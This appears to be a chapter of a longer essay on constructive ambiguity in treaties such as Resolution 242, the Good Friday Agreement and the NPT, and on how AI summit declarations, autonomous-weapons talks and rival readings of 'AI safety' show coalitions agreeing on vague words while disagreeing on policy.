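When governments disagree about what a treaty requires, they have no attorney general to set conditions and rarely a court that both will obey. Diplomats still leave important terms vague on purpose, a practice they call constructive ambiguity. Some of the resulting agreements have worked fairly well. The Good Friday Agreement ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland, although the parties argued for years about what it required them to do about weapons. Other agreements have left the dispute almost unchanged. Whether an agreement works seems to depend less on how vague it is than on whether each side still has something the other wants.

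### Why negotiators leave words open

In constructive ambiguity, the parties choose wording so ambiguous that both can accept it without giving up their contradictory positions, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Constructive ambiguity in Middle East peacemaking*. People usually credit the term to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who negotiated between Israel and its neighbours in the 1970s.

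One reason to leave a clause vague is a deadline. If negotiators have settled most of a text and the talks are about to end, insisting on precise wording for the last clause could lose them the whole agreement. Vague wording also lets each leader tell supporters at home that the clause means what they hoped, even when the two sides hoped for opposite things.

Negotiators also hope that relations will improve before anyone tests the text. Laura Rockwood, a former lawyer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives an example in *Negotiation in International Relations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. In its first reports on Iran's nuclear program in 2003, the agency deliberately avoided the word "noncompliance". Under its statute, a finding of noncompliance goes to the UN Security Council. The agency's board made that finding in September 2005, so the softer wording gave diplomats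 about two years to seek a settlement, but they didn't reach one.

In *When is ‘Enough’ Enough?*, Troitskiy argues that ambiguity can help negotiators close a deal. But one of his cases, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, did not hold. Ukraine and Russia never agreed on how much self-rule the agreements gave the Russian-backed areas, or on the order of steps to carry them out, and Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 ended them.

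Diplomats generally know that the other side reads a vague clause differently, so they can plan for the dispute. The engineer and the researcher couldn't, because each thought the other shared their idea of the goal. The people who vote on an agreement may also be unaware that the two sides read it differently.

### Three disputed texts

The table gives the disputed words of three well-known texts, together with the decision that forced the readings apart.

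| Text | Disputed words | Stricter reading | Looser reading | Dividing decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 242 (1967) | Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" | From all of them | From some of them | Where to draw the border |
| Good Friday Agreement (1998) | Parties will "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years | The IRA must start disarming before its allies join the government | Its allies must try to persuade it, and can govern meanwhile | Whether to form a government before the IRA gives up any weapons |
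| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI (1968) | "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament | Countries with nuclear weapons must get rid of them | They must negotiate sincerely, without a deadline | Whether to renew or enlarge an arsenal |

### "From territories occupied"

In the June 1967 war, Israel captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank from Jordan and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November the Security Council unanimously passed a British draft that called for both an Israeli withdrawal and respect for every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries".

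The omission of the word was deliberate. India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed a withdrawal from "all the territories", and the Soviet Union wanted Israel to return to its positions from before the war. Israel and the United States would not accept either. Just before the vote, India's delegate said that his government understood the British draft to require withdrawal from all the territories. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, told the Council that only the resolution itself would bind its members. No comparable record survives to show whether the ambiguity in OpenAI's mission was deliberate.

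Both sides can find support in the rest of the text. The preamble rejects "the acquisition of territory by war", and the French version has "des territoires occupés", which normally means "from the occupied territories". Supporters of the looser reading answer that the Council negotiated in English, and that nobody would need to agree on secure boundaries if the old lines came back. Some took a middle position, such as the American secretary of state, William Rogers, who said in 1969 that any changes to the old lines should be "insubstantial".

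Egypt eventually got back all of Sinai. It signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979, and Israel had withdrawn by 1982, except from a small strip at Taba that arbitrators later awarded to Egypt. Israel then argued that it had met its obligation, since Sinai made up most of the captured land. Israel applied its own law to the Golan Heights in 1981 and still controls the West Bank.

The same words therefore led to full withdrawal on one front and an open-ended occupation on others. Egypt could offer peace with the strongest Arab army, but the Palestinians, whom the resolution didn't name, had much less to offer. Israel held the land, so its reading prevailed in practice as long as negotiations failed.

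The Oslo Accords of the 1990s, in which Israel and the Palestinians agreed on limited Palestinian self-government, relied heavily on constructive ambiguity. Brookings' *When ambiguity is destructive* argues that this ambiguity only produced confusion and eroded trust. Disagreements about what the provisions meant led to long delays and renegotiation, and the parties never carried out some of what they had signed. But it's hard to tell how much of the distrust came from the wording, because the two sides also disagreed about borders, refugees and Jerusalem. Exact wording might also have prevented them from reaching any agreement.

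### Weapons and government in Northern Ireland

About 3,500 people died in the three decades of conflict before the Good Friday Agreement of April 10, 1998. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought to end British rule. Under the agreement, Sinn Féin, the party allied with the IRA, was to share power with unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom.

On the last day, several Ulster Unionist negotiators objected that Sinn Féin could enter government while the IRA kept its weapons. Prime Minister Tony Blair gave their leader, David Trimble, a letter saying he thought disarmament "should begin straight away". Sinn Féin hadn't agreed to this, and the letter wasn't part of the agreement. Trimble accepted the deal, but his colleague Jeffrey Donaldson walked out. The following month, 71 percent of Northern Ireland's voters approved the agreement.

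The power-sharing government took office in December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA hadn't given up a single weapon. The IRA then promised to put its arms "beyond use", a phrase that avoided any suggestion of surrender, and let two foreign statesmen inspect some of its stores. This was enough for Britain to restore the government in May 2000. Trimble resigned in July 2001 because the IRA still hadn't begun to disarm, and the IRA gave up its first weapons that October.

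A year later the government collapsed again over allegations of an IRA spy ring. Blair now demanded "acts of completion" instead of further carefully worded statements. His chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, later wrote that ambiguity had been essential at the start but had begun to undermine the agreement, so they had to remove it. In September 2005 an independent commission under the Canadian general John de Chastelain reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use, and that a Catholic priest and a Protestant minister had watched it happen. Power-sharing resumed in May 2007.

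The government had operated for only about 31 of the 89 months since it first took office. The moderates who had made the deal suffered much of the political damage. By the time the government resumed, voters had moved from Trimble's party to the Democratic Unionists, who had opposed the agreement, and from the moderate nationalists to Sinn Féin.

Defenders of broad goals can still cite this case. Sinn Féin would probably have refused to sign an agreement that made disarmament a condition of entering government, and Trimble could hardly have signed one that ruled the condition out. The violence never returned to its earlier level. Critics are right that the postponed dispute did a lot of damage to the new government, but that government wouldn't have existed if the agreement had settled the dispute.

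The parties eventually settled the dispute because each could withhold something. Unionists could keep Sinn Féin out of office, and the IRA could keep its guns. They also had a commission whose report on the weapons most people believed, though some unionists complained that it published no photographs or inventory.

### Article VI and nuclear disarmament

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain between five countries that had nuclear weapons and others that promised never to get them. In 1967 Mexico proposed that the nuclear states promise to negotiate on specific steps, including a ban on all nuclear tests and the elimination of their stockpiles. The final text refers only to "effective measures". It also pairs nuclear disarmament with a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which covers conventional weapons too, so a nuclear state can argue that the world has to make progress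 on both.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice favored the stricter reading. It advised unanimously that countries must both pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament, but its opinion wasn't binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later sued Britain, India and Pakistan. The court dismissed the cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they began, so, as in Musk's lawsuit, the judges never ruled on the disputed promise.

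The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and much of it came through treaties between Washington and Moscow that set exact limits and allowed inspections. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably contributed little. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its own stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and said this was consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The increase was a breach under the stricter reading of Article VI, but the article sets no numerical limit on warheads.

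The countries without nuclear weapons used to have some leverage, because the treaty would expire after 25 years unless its members extended it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for further promises. In 2000 the nuclear states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without setting a date.

Many of the disappointed countries then wrote a precise text. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The exact wording kept out the governments whose behavior it was meant to change, much as defenders of broad goals would expect.

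The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. The others have reason to stay even if the disarmament pledge in Article VI is never fulfilled, because the treaty makes it less likely that their neighbours will build a bomb.

### What research on peace agreements can show

Three famous texts can't show whether vague agreements usually fail sooner. The closest systematic research is on peace agreements, and most of it measures how much an agreement covers, not how clearly it is written.

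Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, compared how long peace lasted after 48 post-1945 cease-fires between states, allowing for differences such as whether one side had clearly won. Stronger agreements, with provisions such as demilitarized zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle disputes, led to longer peace. For civil wars, *Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace* (2013) used data on periods of peace between 1946 and 2010 and likewise found that better designed agreements, meaning those that dealt more fully with the obstacles to cooperation, had a significant effect.

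A study of 156 peace agreements from 1975 to 2011, described in Peace Science Digest, ranked them by their number of provisions. This measure ranks an agreement with thirty vague promises above one with five exact ones, and it gives a clause about flags the same weight as one about disarming an army. Foday-Musa's *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements* looks at specificity directly and argues that vague provisions obstruct implementation and give opportunities to "spoilers", people who want the peace to fail.

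All such comparisons face the problem that negotiators may choose vague wording where agreement was already hardest. Suppose 100 wars end in a signed text. In 50 of them the parties are close, they write a precise text, and peace lasts in 80 percent of cases. In the other 50 the parties are far apart, and they write a precise text in 10 cases and a vague one in 40. Peace lasts in 40 percent of these cases with either wording. Overall, peace then lasts after 73 percent of the precise texts and only 40 percent of the vague ones, even though the wording made no difference.

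The bias can also go the other way and make precision look less useful than it is, because parties that deeply distrust each other may insist on spelling out everything while friendly governments don't bother. These data also exclude talks that ended without any text, which is often the alternative to a vague agreement.

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram avoided part of the problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, a nonbinding set of standards for national human rights institutions. Governments had almost no chance to water down the controversial parts, so the firm and flexible wording didn't simply reflect what they had found easy or hard. Linos and Pegram checked 22 safeguards in 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian governments both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian governments ignored the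 flexible ones or even reduced their efforts on them.

This is the best evidence that wording has an effect of its own, and it suggests that governments are less likely to carry out vague clauses. However, it measures whether governments did what a text recommended, not whether an agreement survived. A vague clause that nobody carries out may still keep the parties talking, as in Northern Ireland.

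### AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

So far, governments have agreed on AI mostly through non-binding summit declarations. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

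They could do so partly because the declaration left them free to decide what followed from it. It uses the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times and twice allows for different "national circumstances". In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and nobody could show that this broke the declaration.

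A narrower text from the same summit had fewer supporters. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, but not China. This is weak evidence that precision shrinks a coalition, because the list doesn't show whether China refused or the hosts left it out of the session.

The Paris summit of February 2025 shows that broad wording doesn't guarantee broad support. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reports that 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission backed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that China and India signed but the United States and Britain did not, and that the summit sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

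The two governments gave different reasons. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't say enough about national security. So Britain found the text too vague, while the United States apparently found it too close to regulation. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" are loose words, but they suggest a political program, which a government can reject even if the words are left undefined.

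Both governments endorsed the declaration of the latest summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports endorsements from 86 countries and two international organizations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. ThePrint (2026) lists Russia among the endorsers.

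The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from eleven days before the adoption, suggests how the organizers achieved this. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safe" or "risk". At Bletchley the governments had called it urgent to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", whereas the New Delhi draft calls it important to understand "the potential security aspects" more deeply. Governments may have edited the draft before adopting it, but one of its main sentences appears unchanged in the final declaration, as quoted by Daily Sabah, which found no concrete commitments there.

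From 2023 to 2026, the number of endorsers roughly tripled, while the text lost its most definite statement about danger. A country that fears catastrophe gained little from the extra signatures. Bletchley's most useful product was an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the researcher Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. As at the British business school, people with different aims got something done together once they had a specific task and a deadline.

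### Autonomous weapons and the decision of November 21, 2026

The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to a note at the top of the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Governments discuss weapons separately, in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

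In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a report in September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon roughly as one that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, and it requires human judgment and control over such weapons.

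The chair tried to limit disagreement about this description before the vote. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, he stated for the record that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what someone designed it to do. A company therefore couldn't escape the description by calling an autonomous attack drone a surveillance aircraft.

Turkey's delegate then said that Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that references to human control created no new legal standard and that the word "must" only restated duties a country already had. He added that nobody should treat the experts' work as leading to a binding agreement or as a foundation for one. Austria took the opposite position the following week, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate wanted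 the November conference to authorize negotiations on a binding agreement, with the agreed text as their basis. As with Resolution 242, the parties adopted the text while openly stating incompatible readings of it.

At the November conference, Austria and six other countries proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, and 98 states supported this or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On November 21 the members gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The members won't decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished.

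Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, allowed for both judgments, describing a "glass half full or half empty" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

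The November decision is more transparent than most constructive ambiguity because everyone knows which question remains open and when it should come up again, which avoids accusations of betrayal. Two years of drafting could show whether engineers can define "control" well enough to test it, but better definitions won't settle the disagreement about binding rules, which is mostly about whether countries want to give up a military advantage.

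Delay also hurts supporters of a treaty more than countries that want to build these weapons. Those countries can keep building them, and each new system gives them another reason to refuse a ban. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. This leaves the treaty's supporters in the weaker position, much like the countries without nuclear weapons after they agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

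The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In the 1990s, when the same convention's consensus rule blocked a full ban on landmines, a group of countries wrote their own treaty. Most countries have since joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The 98 states could agree on exact terms within a few years, and their treaty might discourage other countries from using the weapons, but it would not bind the main military powers.

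### How a treaty differs from an organization

States that share a treaty can live with incompatible readings of it for decades because they don't share a board, staff or assets. Israel and its neighbours could each act on their own version of Resolution 242, and Britain can enlarge its nuclear arsenal while other governments call that illegal. OpenAI, by contrast, has to either release a model or withhold it. A vague treaty therefore often fails slowly, as governments stop expecting anyone to carry it out, and there may be no sudden crisis like OpenAI's five days in November 2023.

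Northern Ireland is the case most like an organization, because its parties had to run a government together. It is also the one where ambiguity repeatedly halted a shared institution. This suggests that a company should expect more trouble from a vague goal than the long life of some vague treaties implies.

An unhappy researcher can also take a job at a rival laboratory, whereas unionists and republicans had to go on living in the same towns, which gave them a strong reason to return to the talks after every collapse. A laboratory's factions would struggle to copy de Chastelain's commission as well. An outside inspector could confirm that a safety test had taken place, much as the commission could confirm that the IRA had put its rifles beyond use, but whether the result made the model safe enough to release would still be a matter of judgment.

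## What people who sign up to "AI safety" agree on

Anyone can join the movement for "AI safety" by using the phrase, and nobody has the authority to define the phrase or expel a member. Most people who use it agree that AI could do serious harm and that somebody should test powerful systems before the public depends on them. They agree much less about which harms matter most, and therefore about what governments and companies should do.

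### Four readings of "AI safety"

"AI safety" can mean preventing human extinction, preventing the harms AI already causes, or making products that work as intended, which many engineers and customers want. Governments often think first of hackers, weapons and foreign rivals.

*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) describes an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with race or gender. A software tester may find no bug, because nobody instructed the system to look for such connections, and no hacker has interfered with it. If the system doesn't explain its decision, the applicant can hardly prove that it discriminated against her. Deepak P. worries that such a system could still pass as "safe AI". It clearly fails if safety means preventing present harms, but it could pass on the other three readings.

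The table gives the answer each reading most naturally supports on three disputed policies.

| Reading | Pause training of the most powerful models | Restrict exports of AI chips | Publish model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | Yes, preferably everywhere at once | Yes if it slows the race, no if it rules out a deal with China | No: nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Prevent present harms | Of little use: harmful systems are already on sale | Largely beside the point | Often yes: outsiders can check the model for bias |
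| Make products reliable | No: test each product instead | Largely beside the point | Unclear: customers can test the model, but its maker can't repair every copy |
| Protect national security | Only if rival countries stop too | Yes | No, if rivals could use the model |

People who hold any of the four readings support testing models before release, but they want different tests. Checking whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent won't reveal whether it turns down qualified women.

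### What the open letters asked for

The AI safety movement has no founding document, so its open letters are the closest thing to a record of what its members agree on. Four of these letters have drawn particular attention.

| Statement | What it asks for | Some of the signers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the heads of two AI companies | Who decides whether training can resume |
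| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction "a global priority" | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Any policy, and harms such as discrimination |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | Who decides whether the conditions are met, and anything about existing systems |
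| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Rejecting Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Safety researchers, accelerationists, critics of both | Any law or pause, and what a safe company would do |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the most specific demand of the four. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

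People could support the letter's specific demand for different reasons. The institute warned in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers didn't necessarily reflect the signers' views. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signers about their motives. According to Wired's August 2023 account of the study, relatively few of them saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, and many doubted that the pause would happen. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures and wide publicity, but no leading developer stopped training.

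The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the Statement on AI Risk two months later. Its single 22-word sentence ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman could sign it alongside Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, because it committed none of them to anything. The statement probably made it easier for politicians to discuss extinction at the Bletchley summit that November, though ChatGPT's success had already made AI a political subject.

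The signers could agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI was a global priority and still disagree about a specific bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

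The Statement on Superintelligence went back to making a demand. "Superintelligence" here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on October 22. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 signatures.

Signers quoted in the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gave different reasons not to build superintelligence now. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and serve advertisements. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about extinction.

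They also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". On Russell's reading, a developer could go ahead once it had shown that its system was safe, but under a ban it would also need the government to lift the ban.

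Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently counted everyone in the institute's poll who did not support today's unregulated development. A much smaller majority, 64 percent, thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, a charge close to glosslighting.

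The signers include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, several leaders of PauseAI, and Oliver Hart, the economist who studied incomplete contracts. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas that led many safety researchers to worry about extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

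The wording helps explain how they could sign the same text. The signers say that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". An accelerationist can take this to mean rules so strict that only rich companies could follow them. But Constantin reports that the center, in its own announcement, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, which is nearly the opposite complaint. "Amass power" can also be read in different ways. Someone who wants AI to be available to everyone may fear that Anthropic will keep control of it, while Soares may fear that Anthropic will lose control of it.

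The coalition's members only had to agree on an opponent. If they had tried to add a sentence on what Anthropic should do instead, PauseAI would presumably have asked Anthropic to stop, and Verdon would have objected. Even Soares, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), wrote that he had no "confident answer" about whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do so more safely than the competition. He was confident only that a company doing so must also try hard to change the circumstances that push it to race.

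So far the statement has mostly produced publicity. In *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They also reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the warning didn't prevent the sale even if many investors took it seriously.

### Should a careful company stop on its own?

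People who share an interpretation can still disagree on policy. In the weeks before the statement, people who all feared extinction argued about whether a company that shared their fear should stop building AI even if its rivals continued.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticized OpenAI's openness in 2015, started the argument with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the idea that careful companies should halt and their worried employees should quit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause that everyone joins, but he thinks it will probably fail. He argues that much of humanity's chance then depends on Plan C, in which the most careful companies reach powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe, and that this plan gets worse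 if careful people quit.

Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world agrees on a pause, which would prevent a catastrophe, and that without a pause, careful companies have a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 55 percent. Now suppose that mass resignations raise the chance of a pause to 12 percent but cut the companies' chance by a fifth, to 40 percent. The overall chance falls to about 47 percent. But if the companies' chance was only 5 percent and falls to 4, the resignations raise the overall chance slightly, from 14.5 to 15.5 percent. Under these assumptions, resignations help only if the companies' chance was below about 10 percent before them.

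People can therefore share a goal and a favorite policy and still want opposite things from an Anthropic employee, because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz says something similar about the whole company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods.

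Others reject Alexander's choice of options. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of stopping to help even Plan C. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI safety institute who later signed the statement against Anthropic, proposes a conditional pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would stop its capability research, move the researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't stop too.

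Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he calls it "basically the exact same thing" as the plan of nationalists who want America to dominate AI, since both groups would race because they consider themselves the good guys. He thinks AI thinkers around San Francisco have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second (quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace 2026). The "small-coalition" label fits Plan C better than it fits the statement against Anthropic, which had brought together an unusually large coalition ten days before Buterin wrote.

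### Two governments drop the word "safety"

Governments have had to be more specific about AI safety than letter-writers, because an institute with a budget must choose what to test. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. According to Deepak P., the British government warned in the paper introducing its institute that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but neither country's plans did much to address harms that people can't easily see.

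In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study how people use AI to commit crimes. The institute kept working on loss of human control, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

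The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. In September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #172* that the government has since told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations.

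Both governments chose the national security reading, which set back people worried about discrimination the most. Those worried about extinction kept more of what they wanted, at least in Britain, because many national security tests also help assess extinction risk. One example is testing whether a model can help terrorists make a virus. But if CAISI keeps its results secret, independent researchers can't use them.

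The new names probably didn't cause these changes. Each country had elected a new government since 2023, and in Washington especially the new leaders distrusted the old agenda. This fits the view that power matters more than wording, although critics had more grounds to ask why an institute ignored bias when its name included "safety" than they do now that it includes "security".

### Agreement on research in Singapore

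Between the two renamings, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on April 26, 2025, to agree on priorities for safety research. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several governments, all contributing as individuals. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting topics into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

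They managed this partly by setting some disputes aside, and readers can see which ones. They limited the document to technical research and left out policy research, so nobody had to take a position on a pause or on export controls. They also defined their terms only for use in the document and made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than others.

Song and colleagues also point to research that competitors would gain from sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety standards because a crash hurts the whole industry. AI developers may also want to share methods for checking systems or for setting risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco can agree on how to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks even if they disagree about whose government should have the model.

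This resembles the agreement on particulars that Cass Sunstein recommended to judges, and it is probably the most useful kind available to a divided field. But a list of topics is easier to agree on than a budget. A funder with money for only three projects would have to rank the topics, and the different readings of "safety" would matter again. Five contributors, including Tegmark and Hendrycks, later signed the statement against Anthropic, although an Anthropic employee had contributed alongside them. Agreement on research evidently hadn't settled their views of the company.

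### Does the field form camps?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas have argued since 2023 that the two camps journalists often describe, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction, are mostly a caricature. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) calls these stereotyped camps Ethics and Alignment. The pause letter seemed to confirm the division, because some researchers who study the harms of AI criticized the letter for drawing attention to speculative dangers.

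They accept that Alignment and Ethics differ in some ways. People close to Alignment think AI is much more likely to escape control, and they tend to count benefits and harms across everyone, including future generations. People close to Ethics give priority to those who are already badly off. But both groups doubt AI companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same regulations. People in the same supposed camp may also disagree on many other questions, such as whether to publish models and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic.

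Bristow and colleagues worry about the caricature of two groups that disagree about everything, because when people sort themselves into those groups, fewer of them can explain one side to the other. Their paper draws on published arguments rather than a survey, so it shows that mixed positions exist but not how common they are.

Surveys give some evidence of both shared concern and separate camps. Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. So worry about extinction isn't confined to a small camp, though the 72 percent may have had different kinds of research in mind. In a survey of 111 experts, published in 2025,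 Severin Field found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The evidence suggests that people in the field hold a range of opinions but are much more divided in whom they work with. In a 2025 study of 6,442 papers from major conferences, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the two. People usually write papers with colleagues who use the same methods, so this doesn't prove hostility or even disagreement. But it does mean that the field depends on relatively few people to carry ideas between safety and ethics.

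### When leaving is cheap

These disagreements haven't produced anything like OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, partly because a movement's members lose little by parting. A researcher who signs a letter gives up no salary and ties no money to the other signers, so in terms of Hart's theory, she has made no investment that they could hold up. If she dislikes the next letter, she can decline to sign it and still join the same people on a third.

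People do form new coalitions this way. PauseAI, the Congress of Christian Leaders and an institute of America's main trade union federation all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Eight months later, PauseAI's leaders signed a text with Verdon. The unions and churches didn't have to approve of him, and neither coalition had to decide what the other meant by safety.

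A coalition that members can easily leave can't demand much of them. Signers of the pause letter kept building AI, and signers of the Statement on AI Risk took opposite sides on SB 1047 without breaking any promise. The movement also can't stop a company from calling itself safe. The statement against Anthropic is about as close as the movement can come to expelling anyone, and it works only if customers, investors or employees care.

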